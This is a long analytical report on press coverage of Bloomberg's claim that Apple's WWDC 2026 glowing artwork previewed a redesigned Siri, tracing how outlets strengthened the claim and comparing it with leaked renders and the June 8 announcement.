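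MacRumors added that the Dynamic Island is on the iPhone 14 Pro and later models, but Apple Intelligence needs at least an iPhone 15 Pro, so 14 Pro owners would probably miss at least part of the new design.

### Why a glow shows better on black

Neither 9to5Mac nor PhoneArena gave a technical reason why the effect should be strongest in dark mode. The explanation below is this report's own, not Bloomberg's, and uses only basic computer graphics arithmetic. It affects how strong a clue the black background is.

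A screen makes each pixel out of red, green and blue light. Software stores the amount of each colour as a number from 0, which is no light, to 1, which is the most the pixel can show. A simple way to draw a glow is to blur a bright shape and add the blurred copy to whatever lies behind it:

displayed value = background + glow, with 1 as the maximum

If the glow adds 0.3 to each pixel's brightness, a black pixel goes from 0 to 0.3 and visibly lights up. A white pixel is already at 1, the most the screen can show, so it doesn't change and the glow disappears.

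Colour suffers before the glow vanishes completely. Take a bluish glow that adds 0.1 to red, 0.2 to green and 0.5 to blue:

| Background | Red | Green | Blue | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (all three at 0) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | A clear blue |
| Middle grey (all at 0.5) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 | A pale blue |
| Light grey (all at 0.9) | 1 | 1 | 1 | White, with no blue left |
| White (all at 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | No change |

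On light grey, the glow still brightens the background slightly, but all three colour channels reach their maximum, so the blue disappears. An interface that identifies Siri by its colours would largely fail to do so on that background.

The difference looks larger to the eye, which responds more to ratios of brightness than to absolute differences. If the numbers stand for amounts of light, adding 0.3 makes a background of 0.05 seven times as bright but a background of 0.6 only one and a half times as bright, although neither sum reaches the limit.

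Designers can still put something like a glow on a white page by mixing colours instead of adding light. Mixing 30% of a strong blue (0.2 red, 0.4 green, 1 blue) with 70% white gives 0.76 red, 0.82 green and 1 blue, which is a visible pale blue. But the red and green values have dropped, so the page gives off less light and the result looks more like a tint or a coloured shadow than a lamp.

All this supports what Gurman wrote about dark mode, but he could have predicted it without a source telling him, because nearly every glow looks best on a dark background.

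It also undermines the black background as a separate clue. A designer who wanted a glowing "26" for any reason would almost have to put it on black, so treating the glow and the background as two clues counts one design decision twice. Suppose that 95% of glowing logos have a dark background, whether or not they preview a new Siri. In the odds formula for the glow, the black background would then multiply the odds by 95 ÷ 95, or 1, leaving them unchanged. Apple had also used black for the 2024 logo.

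The link to dark mode is also weaker than it sounds, because the Dynamic Island is black in light mode too, so a cursor inside it would glow against black in either mode. The setting would matter mainly for light that spilled past the Island's edge, and for the search field in the Siri app if Apple gave the app a light version. The black artwork therefore fits the Island at least as well as it fits dark mode. By late May, Gurman was reporting that the new Siri interface had no light version for the time being.

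## How the press read and retold the report

At least nineteen outlets retold Gurman's comparison between the artwork and Siri before the June conference, most of them within three days. None cited its own source for the design, so reading several of the articles gave no more reason to believe Gurman's report than reading one.

Some outlets seem to have drawn on other outlets' summaries as well as on Bloomberg. Kamil, at the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET, credited "Bloomberg via 9to5Mac". *Apple hints at revamped Siri interface which may arrive with iOS 27* (Shrivastava, 2026) credited Gurman, but several of its sentences on the glow follow 9to5Mac's almost word for word. Apple World Today's *Apple’s 2026 WWDC logo may be teasing a new look for Siri* (2026) is similarly close to AppleInsider's article. AppleInsider called the effect in the logo "light bloom", and Apple World Today attributed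 that comparison to Gurman, who wrote only "highlighted" in the passage that others quoted.

Nusca (2026), in *What to expect at Apple’s WWDC*, covered Gurman's latest reporting for Fortune without mentioning the artwork. Nusca included the chatbot-like Siri and Gurman's claim that a memory shortage might delay the next Mac Studio to October and a touchscreen MacBook Pro to January. Nusca also asked whether the new Siri would persuade investors that Apple still had a chance in AI. The omission of the artwork suggests that its resemblance to the new Siri mattered little to anyone mainly interested in what Siri could do.

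### Who noticed the resemblance

Gurman made the comparison, and most outlets credited him. Zhitong's *Apple AI major update* (2026), written for investors, was among the most careful, presenting it as something Gurman "believes". Asma's *WWDC 2026 teaser hints at Siri redesign in iOS 27* never names him, but uses the phrase "Reports suggest" and credits Bloomberg in its last line.

A few outlets credited someone else with noticing the likeness between the artwork and the Siri redesign. In *The WWDC 2026 logo could be a huge clue about the future*, on the design site Creative Bloq, Fear wrote that "fans speculate" about the glow, then cited Gurman for the cursor and the Dynamic Island. Gotechtor credited "the internet" with making the connection and found that Bloomberg's reporting supported it. In *WWDC 2026 teaser suggests a smarter Siri coming to iOS 27*, Vikhyat presented the likeness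 as the outlet's own observation, writing that the rumoured design "lines up closely" with the artwork.

This makes one claim look like two that agree, as if fans had spotted something in a logo and a reporter with inside sources had then described the same thing. It would have been real corroboration if fans who knew nothing about the design had predicted it from the picture, but neither Fear nor Gotechtor quotes a fan who guessed Siri before Gurman's newsletter came out. The blogger kalebcadle did interpret the logo in March, but guessed Spotlight. The one fan theory that Fear describes in any detail is that Lil' Finder Guy, an Apple mascot, could be the next Siri, which has nothing to do with the glow.

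PhoneArena's list of earlier hints may also have come from Gurman. Zhitong attributed almost the same list to him, with Apple Intelligence in place of Liquid Glass. PhoneArena was therefore probably repeating more of Gurman's argument, not checking his claim against Apple's record.

### How "looks similar" became "a preview"

About the likeness, Gurman wrote only that the new design "looks similar" to the highlighted "26". MacRumors kept those words, and MacTrast's *WWDC 2026 Graphic Teases Revamped Siri Interface for iOS 27* nearly copies the MacRumors summary. Other outlets claimed a closer connection. The Keyword treated the light in the artwork and in the interface as a single effect, and the Gizmodo article copied on diyhaven858.wasmer.app turned the comparison into a prediction.

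The table orders the versions roughly by how much they claim, so a version isn't necessarily based on the ones above it.

| Outlet | How it described the likeness | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gurman, as quoted by 9to5Mac | "It looks similar" to the highlighted "26" | The original wording |
| MacRumors | Siri will "apparently" have a glowing cursor that looks similar to the "26" | "It" now clearly means the cursor |
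| MacTrast | The same, without "apparently" | The cursor sounds more certain |
| Shrivastava | The expanded pill glows "in the same fashion" as the poster | Similar becomes the same |
| The Keyword | Apple is testing the "same glow effect" | Two similar effects become one |
| PhoneArena | The "26" "mirrors this exact interaction" | A lit number now depicts a whole sequence of events |
| The Gizmodo copy | The glow of the "26" "will be" part of Siri's look | A comparison becomes a forecast |
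| MacDailyNews | Sources say the effect "directly hints" at the new Siri | A comparison becomes inside information |
| Gotechtor | If Apple's record holds, the glow is "a preview" and "not just a design choice" | A comparison becomes a conclusion about intent |

Most of these changes are small, and a hurried writer could make any of them without noticing. Calling two effects "the same" rather than "similar" makes coincidence seem much less likely, because many unrelated things look alike, but two teams at one company are unlikely to produce an identical effect by accident. MacDailyNews made the biggest change, probably by mistake.

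But the certainty about Apple's intent came from Gurman himself. He wrote without qualification that Siri's new look "is what Apple is highlighting", under a headline that said the interface was hidden in the teaser. Apple World Today paraphrased this fairly when it wrote that the logo "is meant to tease" the new Siri. Many retellings repeated Gurman's claim but also strengthened his more modest observation about what the picture looked like, until it sounded like proof.

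A MacRumors headline changed in the same way. On April 19 the site wrote in its headline that the "WWDC 2026 Graphic" teased a major feature. Later that week it ran the story again, with almost the same text, as *Apple Teases Major iOS 27 Feature*. The new headline implies that Apple hinted at the feature on purpose, even though a graphic can resemble a product by accident.

The explanation for the black background changed in similar ways as outlets repeated it. Kamil repeated 9to5Mac's link to dark mode without qualification, and PhoneArena called the background deliberate. Shrivastava restored some doubt by writing that Apple "is believed" to have chosen black because of dark mode. iClarified's *Apple's WWDC26 Teaser Hints at Major Siri Redesign for iOS 27* (2026) made the weaker claim that the backdrop fitted.

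iClarified also remarked that Apple's clues sometimes "only make sense in hindsight". That is a bigger concession than it sounds. If people can read the clues only once they know the product, the clues don't help anyone predict it.

Creative Collaboration's *Apple may have given us a big hint about AI Siri* (2026), a repost of a Mashable article, is unusually frank about how little evidence there is. It calls Gurman a "famed Apple oracle" and describes him as ruling out "a simple stylistic choice", but it qualifies his claim with "If he's correct" and calls the hint "not much to go on".

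Like MacRumors and 9to5Mac, other outlets disagreed about which part of Siri resembled the "26". iClarified saw the likeness in the coloured light around the Island's edge, and Asma saw it in the interface as a whole. Dedezade wrote in the magazine Stuff (*iOS 27 could completely change how you use Siri on your iPhone*) that the number reflected "a new visual style", which could cover almost anything. With so many versions, nearly any light Apple put near the top of the screen in June would match one. Gurman's description of a glowing cursor beside a particular prompt was a much riskier prediction, so he deserves more credit for it than for the general resemblance.

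### What the outlets added

iClarified probably made the most useful addition. It read "Search or Ask" as a sign that Siri would become a starting point for searches as well as questions, and would depend less on voice. This reading is based on a detail of the design, not the artwork, and it agrees with the March report that Siri would merge with Spotlight.

PhoneArena's Johanna Romero argued that a Siri in the Dynamic Island would be less intrusive. She barely used Siri on her iPhone Air except for navigation through CarPlay, Apple's system for car dashboards, and she welcomed an assistant that wouldn't take over her screen. Dedezade described the change similarly. Both writers overstate the change a little, because Siri stopped filling the iPhone's screen in 2020, and the iOS 18 design left the app in use visible inside a glowing border. Moving Siri to the Island would mainly remove that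 border. According to the March report, results would also open in a larger panel, so Siri might take up more of the screen when it shows them.

Romero also expected the new Siri to be "more functional" for people who use it every day. That may be true, but it depends much more on the new models and features than on where Siri appears.

Dedezade also mentioned a rumour that Apple was trying to shrink the Dynamic Island on future iPhones by moving more of the face-recognition hardware under the display, and thought Siri's interface would then have to adapt. This seems a minor problem, because in this design the Island expands whenever the user calls up Siri.

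The article about the logo's harsh glare, copied on diyhaven858.wasmer.app, is likely Gizmodo's, since the copy's pictures load from Gizmodo's site. Mashable also called the light harsh. If the artwork is that harsh, there is another reason to prefer "similar" to "the same". A cursor that glared as strongly as the "26" would make the text beside it hard to read, so Apple would presumably have to soften the effect for everyday use.

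The Gizmodo article also claimed that Siri's appearance had "barely come up", apart from the rumour about the Dynamic Island. But that rumour already described most of the design, including the prompt and a glowing icon.

Two outlets described the glow as extending beyond Siri. AppleInsider's opening referred to "a more blown-out white-light appearance in iOS 27", as if the whole system would change, although the rest of the article applied the effect only to Siri. The Keyword credited Gurman with the idea that the glow might extend to calls and navigation, which none of the other summaries mentions. The Dynamic Island already displays calls and directions, so The Keyword may have confused what the Island does with what Siri would do there.

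### Would Apple advertise a design it might change?

AppleInsider called Gurman "generally quite accurate" but noted that he had left himself "wiggle room" by warning that the interface could change before June. AppleInsider and PhoneArena both argued that the marketing made a change unlikely. That argument is circular, because it assumes that Apple put the design in the artwork on purpose.

Kamil's version avoids the circular reasoning by making the claim conditional. If Apple was indeed teasing Siri's new look, Kamil wrote in effect, the company had "likely settled on it already". This is reasonable, because companies don't usually build a campaign around a style they expect to abandon within weeks.

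The artwork shows a number with light spilling over its edges, which at most commits Apple to a kind of lighting. It doesn't show the Dynamic Island, the words "Search or Ask", a cursor or a results panel, so Apple could have changed all of them without making the picture misleading. The argument also doesn't establish when the new Siri would reach users or whether it would work.

The glowing number is also a weak commitment, because nobody can hold Apple to it. Even Apple's explicit advertisements for Siri in 2024 didn't guarantee the features, so a hint that Apple never acknowledged can't guarantee much.

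Some invented numbers show how little the argument adds even if it is sound. Suppose that a design in testing seven weeks before the keynote has an 80% chance of appearing there, and that the chance rises to 95% if Apple deliberately put it in the artwork. A reader who is 60% sure that Apple did so should expect the design with this probability:

0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 80% = 89%

The artwork raises the probability that the design survives by nine percentage points. Complete certainty about Apple's intent would raise it by only fifteen, because a design so close to its announcement was already likely to survive.

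The best precedent for the argument is the previous Siri redesign. 9to5Mac pointed out that the edge glow arrived in iOS 18, but the features intended for that version of Siri did not ship on time. This makes it somewhat more plausible that a new look shown in marketing would arrive, but not that new features would arrive on schedule.

A "settled" design can still change. Apple released Liquid Glass after hinting at it in the 2025 logo, but Shrivastava mentioned a report that iOS 27 might add more controls over its transparency in response to complaints about readability.

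### Readers' doubts

Many commenters cared less about whether Gurman had decoded the logo than about whether a new look would make Siri better. One of the most popular comments on the MacRumors story, with seven votes, was "Lipstick on a pig". Another reader asked how many coats of paint Siri had by now. In the site's forum, readers complained that Siri rarely got directions right in CarPlay, and one predicted that Apple would rebrand Google's Gemini as Siri and "add some decoration".

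These few comments come from people who chose to post on an Apple rumour site, so they don't represent iPhone owners. Their complaint is still fair to the artwork, which could reveal only how Siri would look. It is less fair to the report, because Gurman also expected Siri to handle several requests at once and to use personal data and the contents of the screen. But Apple had promised much of that in 2024 and delivered the glow without it, so readers had good reason to be wary of another glowing design.

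One commenter at MacDailyNews recalled a 1993 voice interface nicknamed Casper and Apple's Knowledge Navigator, a concept for a talking assistant, and said that neither had gone anywhere. Another remembered a demonstration video from the 1990s in which a Mac understood spoken questions, looked up restaurants and offered to arrange a meeting with colleagues.

PhoneArena ran a poll on how its readers used Siri, with these results from 64 votes:

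| Answer | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Forgets Siri exists until triggering it by accident | 25 | 39% |
| Gave up on Siri and switched to ChatGPT or Gemini | 20 | 31% |
| Uses it daily, so the move to the Island matters a lot | 14 | 22% |
| Uses it only through CarPlay or a HomePod speaker | 5 | 8% |

The poll can't show how common any of these habits is, because the voters chose to take part and none of the joking answers fit someone who uses Siri now and then. Even a random sample of 64 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points on the top answer. The poll does suggest that Romero's less intrusive Siri would modestly benefit people who set it off by accident, because they would have less to dismiss.

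A few forum readers discussed the design. One pointed out that the new Siri would surely also run on Macs, iPads and the iPhone 17e, none of which has a Dynamic Island, and concluded that "There really is no connection" between Siri and the Dynamic Island. That goes too far, because Apple could put Siri in a different place on each device, but the reported design did cover only some of Apple's products.

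Another reader found a glow around the whole screen "a bit too much" but liked its colours, and worried that the logo meant "a boring white light". MacRumors' summary hadn't mentioned colour, but according to AppleInsider's, Gurman had predicted that the light around the Island would match the colours of Siri's animation.

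## New artwork and leaked designs, May 18 to June 7, 2026

Apple sent the press invitations to the WWDC keynote on Monday, May 18. They showed the bird logo of Swift, Apple's programming language, glowing on a dark background above the pun "Coming bright up". The same day, Apple (2026) published the conference schedule and again promised "AI advancements", without mentioning Siri or explaining the artwork. Journalists interpreting the invitation could already have read Gurman's claim that the conference artwork showed Siri.

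### The bird, the rings and "Coming bright up"

The bird in the artwork is the logo of the Swift programming language, an obvious choice for a developer conference. T3's *Apple's WWDC 26 invites give us cheeky clues* (2026) noted that Apple had used the same bird for WWDC 2024. Macworld's *Apple’s WWDC 26 invitation features the tagline ‘Coming Bright Up’* (2026) called the bird "especially prominent" this time and suggested that Apple might have something big planned for Swift. But Macworld's best guess was still that the invitation hinted at Siri, because it expected the Dynamic Island to glow whenever Siri was in use.

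Macworld added that it had made the same guess about Siri when Apple first showed the glowing "WWDC26" text. That was before Gurman's April report, and Gurman didn't describe a glow around the Island until April 19, so Macworld was probably mixing its first impression with things it learned later.

Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC 2026 keynote announced for June 8* (2026) came closer to drawing its conclusion from the artwork alone. It said most rumours had been about what Siri could do, and the glow and the tagline now suggested a new look too. But the article also cites Gurman on Siri's chatbot features, so its author already knew some of his reporting.

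Another image showed glowing rings around the WWDC26 logo. T3 wrote that some people connected the rings with Siri, and suggested that circles might appear at the left end of the Dynamic Island to balance the camera lens on the right. A much simpler explanation is that the rings represent Apple Park, which is ring-shaped. They had already appeared on April 2 in MacRumors' *Apple Sending WWDC 2026 Invites to Special Event Lottery Winners* (2026), a story about invitations to Apple Park. One MacRumors reader saw a black hole in the image, but Tom's Guide, apparently describing the same one, called it "clearly Apple Park".

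Other people saw Liquid Glass in the artwork, and T3 thought the bird looked very much like part of that interface. In *WWDC26 Invite Hints at Siri Inside Liquid Glass* (2026), AppleMagazine combined Siri and Liquid Glass, imagining Siri as a glassy layer that would look different when listening, thinking or acting. The glassy "25" had been a good clue in 2025 because Apple's software didn't look like that yet. By 2026 glass was the normal style of every Apple system, so a glassy bird was a much weaker clue to what was new. Gurman also expected improvements to Liquid Glass in iOS 27, so the bird would have suited the new software even if Apple hadn't changed Siri.

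AppleMagazine called its reading "interpretation, not confirmation" and noted that Apple had never described the invitation as a hint about Siri. But the same article's description of the picture gives the text under the bird as "WWDC26 Siri", which would have settled the question. No other account of the invitation mentions this text, so it is almost certainly a mistake.

The words "Coming bright up" may have meant only that better times were ahead. T3 suggested they could refer to "a brighter future for Siri and Apple Intelligence" instead of an actual light on the screen, and Apple had good reason to promise one after Siri's long delays. AppleInsider (2026) called the tagline cryptic and thought it gave little away. The column *Coming Bright Up* (2026) found hints in the artwork at advanced AI, the new Siri interface, more AI models for developers to build into their apps, and changes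 to Liquid Glass, a list so broad that at least part of it was likely to prove right.

### Matching colours and a Siri that is always dark

On May 26, MacRumors' *iOS 27 Siri Redesign Will Use Dark Color Scheme* (2026) covered an edition of Power On in which Gurman returned to the artwork. He wrote that Apple was "going further" with its latest graphics. The new logo, which 9to5Mac identified as the bird, had the same colours as Siri's animation and the light around its text fields. The cursor in the Search or Ask bar would also blink in those colours. The interface was dark, "without a light-mode option", at least for now.

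The claim about colour is hard to check because descriptions of the bird's colours differed. MacRumors saw subtle pink, dark blue, purple and orange, while 9to5Mac saw gold and blue with bright white light. Tom's Guide's *iOS 27 and Siri could have a new darker look* (2026) called it "the black and white shiny logo". Gurman may have compared exact shades if he had seen the design, but the passage that 9to5Mac quoted doesn't name any colours. The logo is so faint that almost any soft mixture of colours in June would have looked like a match.

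MacRumors also noticed that the bird's colours were much like those of the existing edge glow, but softer and less saturated, so the artwork would have matched Siri fairly well even if Apple had changed nothing. The colours would count as a preview of the new design only if they fit it clearly better than the old one, and at that point only people at Apple or with access to its leaks could make that comparison.

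The claim about darkness revised Gurman's April report. By 9to5Mac's summary, he had said then that the effect was most striking in dark mode, which implied that Siri would look different, and probably duller, in light mode. In May, 9to5Mac understood him to mean that Siri would be dark in both modes.

The two statements don't necessarily conflict, because light spilling past the edge of a dark bar would still show up better over a dark app. Apple may also have dropped a light version between April and May, or Gurman may have only just learned there wasn't one. The phrase "at least for now" suggests he thought Apple might still add one.

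The explanation for the black artwork changed along with the design, and that is harder to defend. In April, the supposed reason for the black was that the glow looked best in dark mode, and in May it was that Siri itself was dark. The artwork had been black since March 23 and fit both versions equally well, so it couldn't have helped anyone decide between them. If Gurman was right about the missing light mode, he learned about it from his reporting and then found that the artwork was consistent with it.

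One commenter on the MacRumors story wrote "We really mean it this time" as a summary of Apple's second Siri redesign in two years.

### The renders of May 28

On May 28, eleven days before the keynote, Bloomberg published its own renders of the new interface, not screenshots. It based them on "information viewed by Bloomberg" and on anonymous people who knew Apple's plans, according to *Apple’s iOS 27 Siri Overhaul and AI Features Previewed in Images* (2026). RedShark News reprinted some of them with the credit "Illustration: 731 / Bloomberg". According to the full text in The Star's *Apple’s iOS 27 Siri overhaul and AI features previewed in new images* (2026), Apple declined to comment. The company often tests several designs, the article said, and the final one could differ.

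Bloomberg didn't say whether "information viewed" meant that reporters saw the software running, saw screenshots of it or read a description, and the answer affects how far the drawings can be trusted. An artist is much more likely to get brightness and exact colour wrong than the words in a text field or the order of the buttons, and the comparison with Apple's artwork depends on brightness and colour. Bloomberg had also just reported that Siri and the conference logo shared their colours. An illustrator who wasn't sure of a shade would naturally have looked at the logo, so any resemblance between the renders and Apple's artwork is poor evidence that the real design resembled the artwork.

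The resemblance wasn't very strong. Macworld's *Massive iOS 27 leak shows off Apple’s new Siri app* (2026) described only "a slight rainbow reflection around the search bar" and predicted that the new Siri would be much more restrained than the blue, purple, pink and orange of 2024. That fits the faint colours of the bird, but not the harsh light of the "26" in the March artwork. If the renders were accurate, the artwork exaggerated Siri's glow a good deal.

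Besides the search bar, the pictures showed a dark Siri app, which MacRumors described as having an "Ask Siri" field at the bottom, a microphone icon for voice mode and a paperclip for attaching files. Old conversations appeared on their own page, as a list or as bubbles. Another picture showed a Siri mode in the Camera app, next to Photo and Video.

9to5Mac's *iOS 27 leak reveals new Siri design, Camera app, more* described the May 28 article as largely repeating Bloomberg's earlier reporting, with illustrations added. A few details had changed, though. On May 12, Gurman had written that people would upload files with a "+" button and press the search bar to choose another AI service. In the May 28 version, the "+" was a paperclip, and a separate button opened the menu of services. These may only be different descriptions of the same design, but Apple could easily still have been changing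 such details.

MacRumors soon blurred the distinction between renders and screenshots. It called the pictures "re-created screenshots" in its text and "Leaked Images" in its headline. By June 1, it was describing the features as "Leaked in Screenshots" in a picture label in *Apple Teases Next Week's WWDC 2026 Event* (2026). One of the site's readers complained that the design in the pictures, which Apple hadn't made, didn't look like "anything Apple would make".

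Bloomberg's renders also couldn't show whether the new Siri worked. Even Apple's own Siri demonstration in 2024 had been closer to an elaborate concept video, according to a report in The Information cited in Engadget's *Here's what Apple's Siri overhaul for iOS 27 could look like* (2026).

### How people would reach Siri

Bloomberg described two ways to call up Siri on the iPhone. The entirely new one began with a swipe, and someone who wanted to find a free hour for an appointment would use it like this:

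1. They swipe down from the top centre of the screen, in any app. The Search or Ask panel opens at the Dynamic Island. It already shows eight frequently used apps, along with suggestions such as a recent web search or recording a voice memo. In the morning or evening it also shows the weather.
2. They type the question in the bar, or tap the microphone and say it. They can also send it to an outside service such as ChatGPT.
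3. Siri checks the calendar and shows the answer on a card that comes out of the Island. There are similar cards for weather forecasts, sports scores, notes and messages.
4. To ask something else, they pull the card down. This opens a conversation in the Siri app, which looks like a thread of text messages.

The other, familiar way to open Siri was to say "Siri" or hold down the power button, which brought up an animation in the Dynamic Island. Bloomberg considered this method better for spoken questions and the swipe better for typing and getting things done.

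People could already type to Siri, but they had to double-tap the bottom edge of the screen, as Macworld noted. A swipe from the top is easier to discover, and people would also use it to open an app or look up a note. Engadget reported that the panel took over parts of the iOS 26 search screen. MacRumors' *What to Expect From WWDC 2026* said the panel would replace Siri Suggestions, the list of recommended apps and actions, but Bloomberg reported that the suggestions would still appear inside it.

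A swipe from the top centre of the iPhone's screen already opened Notification Center, the list of recent alerts, so Apple planned to move that gesture to the top left. According to BGR's *This Is What Apple's Upgraded iOS 27 Siri Might Actually Look Like* (2026), swiping down from the top edge would then open notifications on the left, Siri in the middle and Control Center, which holds quick settings, on the right. On June 5, the Friday before the keynote, Gurman added that new notifications would also slide in from the left. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Notifications Will Slide in From Left Side* (2026) reported that the change might apply only to the iPhone 15 Pro and later models if the Siri panel needed Apple Intelligence.

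Gurman was predicting that millions of people would have to relearn a gesture they used every day so that Apple could give its best-placed swipe to an assistant many of them ignored. One MacRumors reader predicted it would be "the new Copilot button", referring to the key for Microsoft's AI assistant on recent PC keyboards. Gurman's prediction was also risky, because anyone with the test version of iOS 27 could check it immediately and nothing in Apple's artwork had hinted at it.

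### How "Search or Ask" changed its meaning

In April, "Search or Ask" was the prompt people would see when they triggered Siri. By the end of May, it was the name of a panel they opened with a swipe, and saying "Siri" brought up only an animation.

| Bloomberg report | How "Search or Ask" appears | What a spoken "Siri" or the power button brings up |
|---|---|---|
| April 19 | As a prompt with a glowing cursor, when the user triggers Siri | Apparently the same prompt |
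| May 12 | As a bar in the Dynamic Island, after a swipe from the top centre | A large, roughly pill-shaped animation |
| May 28 | As a panel with suggestions, after the same swipe | A redesigned animation in the Island |

Reports of the redesign came before the Swift bird and the renders. Gurman (2026), in *Apple Plans Customizable Camera for Pros, Siri Design Changes in iOS 27*, described Siri as an always-on agent with AI-powered web search. On May 12, 9to5Mac's *iOS 27’s ‘completely rebuilt’ Siri will include a new system-wide search gesture* (2026) quoted his description of the swipe and compared the panel to Spotlight with more advanced results. The next day, iDrop News' *A Modular Camera* listed the pill-shaped animation for voice separately from the "Search or Ask" bar for search.

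9to5Mac treated the swipe as an addition to the earlier reports, but the same article still summarised them as saying that "Search or Ask" would appear after the wake word or a press of the power button. Apple may have first designed the prompt to appear for every kind of request and later limited it to typing. Or Gurman may have known in April what the prompt looked like, but not how people would open it. His word "triggers" could include a swipe, although few readers would have taken it that way.

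The later version makes more sense. A blinking cursor shows where typed text will appear, so it belongs in a search bar and has little purpose when someone has just spoken to the phone.

Gurman's May report makes his April report harder to judge. Someone who held down the power button in June and saw an animation without the words "Search or Ask" could say that he had been wrong in April and right in May. The supposed likeness to the artwork also covered more parts of Siri by May, so more of them could turn out to match it.

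### "All systems glow"

On June 1, a week before the keynote, Apple changed its tagline to "All systems glow", a pun on "all systems go". Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, posted it with a short animation of a glowing Apple logo. Apple also released wallpapers for the iPhone, iPad and Mac, which AppleInsider (2026) described as stills, mostly close-ups, of the "glowing, liquid logo" in the animation. The wallpaper page had a different tagline, "Glow all out", according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares WWDC26 Wallpaper, Playlist, 'Get Ready' Video, and More* (2026).

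MacRumors thought the new tagline probably referred to Siri's dark, glowing design. Christoffel (2026), in *Apple teases ‘All systems glow’ for WWDC*, credited Gurman with saying that both the artwork and the tagline referred to Siri's new animation. Gurman's newsletter came out before the tagline, so either he said this separately or Christoffel extended his claim about the colours to the tagline.

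iDrop News' *‘All Systems Glow’* (2026) wrote that the six-second clip "technically reveals absolutely nothing" except a glowing logo, but also that Gurman had "confirmed" the hint the week before. He hadn't confirmed it in any useful sense. He had repeated his own inference about what Apple meant, with more detail about the design. iDrop News found the theme a bit recycled too, because Apple had already used "It's Glowtime" in 2024, when the glow belonged to the previous Siri. iDownloadBlog's *WWDC26 official Glow All Out wallpapers for iPhone, iPad, Mac* (2026) made a similar point without meaning it as an objection. It thought the tagline might refer to Siri, "which already has a glowing screen effect".

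Cult of Mac's *Apple reveals ‘All systems glow’ tagline, wallpaper and playlist for WWDC26* (2026) said that the glow might mean a broader redesign "or something else entirely", but a few lines later it said that Apple had been "telegraphing its intentions all along". One MacRumors reader feared AI in every part of iOS, and another hoped that the glowing Apple logo would return to the company's computers.

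By now Apple had used three taglines about light, along with a glowing number, rings, bird and Apple logo. Once Apple had chosen the theme in March, the later pictures and puns would have followed whatever the reason for it, so these seven items shouldn't be counted as separate clues. The repetition makes it unlikely that the light on the "26" was one designer's whim, but it doesn't show whether Apple took the theme from Siri or simply liked it.

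On June 5, Macworld's *Bright?* (2026) argued that Apple likes the idea of clues but doesn't want to give away anything useful. It said the 2022 and 2023 taglines, "Call to code" and "Code new worlds", gave programmers no information. Even "Sleek peek", which later seemed to fit Liquid Glass, would have suited almost any product launch. The article advised readers to wait for Monday's keynote, but guessed that "it's probably Siri".

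## The Siri interface Apple announced on June 8, 2026

Apple presented the new Siri on Monday, June 8, during a 76-minute keynote. Mike Rockwell, Apple's head of Siri engineering, called it Siri AI and promised "a brand-new design that reflects the power of Apple Intelligence" (Apple, *Keynote*, 2026). The presenters said little else about its appearance and showed it in demonstrations instead. *Apple unveils new Siri AI, dedicated app, and enhanced Apple Intelligence features* (Hall, 2026) described a dark interface based in the Dynamic Island, which replaced the colourful light around the screen. Journalists tried the new Siri at Apple Park after the keynote, and developers could install the first beta the same day.

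Some of those developers saw no change at first. According to iDrop News' *Siri Finally Grows Up*, Siri in the new beta still answered with the old glowing ring because Apple had put Siri AI behind a waitlist. While they waited, they had what Apple called "Siri Classic". The new look therefore comes with Siri AI, not with iOS 27 as a whole.

### Speaking to Siri

People still start a spoken request by saying "Siri" or "Hey Siri" or by holding down the side button. MacRumors' *Hands-On With iOS 27's Siri AI* described a "glassy new Siri bubble" that then pops up in the Dynamic Island, where the answer also appears. According to MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27*, an animation plays while Siri processes the request, and the bubble then expands into a short response, such as a forecast card for a question about the weather or a Calendar-style list for a question about appointments.

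Swiping down on the response brings up a text bar for another question, with a "+" button for adding images or documents. This is closer to the "+" for uploading files that Gurman described on May 12 than to the paperclip shown in the May 28 renders.

Calling Siri by voice and pressing the button differ mainly in whether Siri answers aloud. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, Siri answers aloud when the user calls it by voice, and also when the user presses the button, unless the phone is then in Silent mode. Users can change this behaviour.

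Neither method starts with a text field, so someone who only speaks to Siri may never see "Search or Ask". In April, Gurman seemed to expect that prompt to appear whenever a user triggered Siri. By May he had linked it to a swipe, and Apple built it that way.

### Search or Ask

In the keynote, Apple's Justin Titi said that iPhone users could "swipe down from the Dynamic Island to search or to start a conversation". Apple's support page tells them to swipe down from the centre of the screen. Both gestures work, but in different places. On the Home Screen, where a downward swipe had long opened Spotlight, iPhone Life's *Start Typing to Siri Right from Your Home Screen* tells users to start in the centre. Inside an app, the swipe has to start at the top centre, according to *iOS 27 Added One Gesture to the Dynamic Island* by Jain, who used the first beta on an iPhone Air for a week.

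Accounts differ slightly on the wording of the prompt in the field. Apple's support page gives it as "Search or ask". MacRumors and Jain wrote "Search or Ask", as Gurman had when he correctly reported the words on March 24, eleven weeks before the keynote. Engadget's *Siri AI first look* (2026) gave it as "Search to ask" after a demonstration at Apple Park. This is probably a slip, since it makes little sense as a prompt and none of the others reported it.

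When Engadget's reporter opened the panel by slowly dragging a finger down an iPad's screen, "a black droplet oozed down" and followed the finger until the swipe was complete. The search bar then appeared, and a split second later a second panel opened below it with suggested apps, actions and recent searches. The user could type or speak a request.

The swipe replaced double-tapping the bottom of the screen, which used to open a text field for Siri. Engadget's reporter welcomed the change because they had mostly triggered the double tap by accident while scrolling or playing games.

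Jain thought the biggest improvement was that search was no longer limited to the Home Screen. He could do a sum in the panel with his banking app open, or look for another app while watching YouTube. Siri could also use what was on the screen, so he asked for a song's release date without naming the song, and for the names of the actors in a Spider-Man trailer. In March, outlets had disagreed about whether Siri would join Spotlight or replace it. According to Jain, Search or Ask replaces Spotlight but keeps its search functions, so both predictions were roughly right.

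In iOS 27, swiping from the top centre of the screen opens Siri once the owner turns on Siri AI. Until then, it opens Notification Center, which PhoneArena says was its purpose when Apple introduced the gesture in iOS 5 in 2011. With Siri AI on, users have to swipe from the top left to see notifications, as Gurman had forecast. One MacRumors reader objected that people would keep smearing the front camera, which sits in the Dynamic Island, and spoiling their selfies. Another reader replied that this was a complaint about touching a touchscreen, and the reply got 25 votes.

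The table puts the main states together. The last row applies whichever way the user began.

| What the user does | What appears | Words in the text field | Where the answer appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "Siri" or "Hey Siri" | The Siri orb in the Dynamic Island | No text field yet | In the Island, and aloud |
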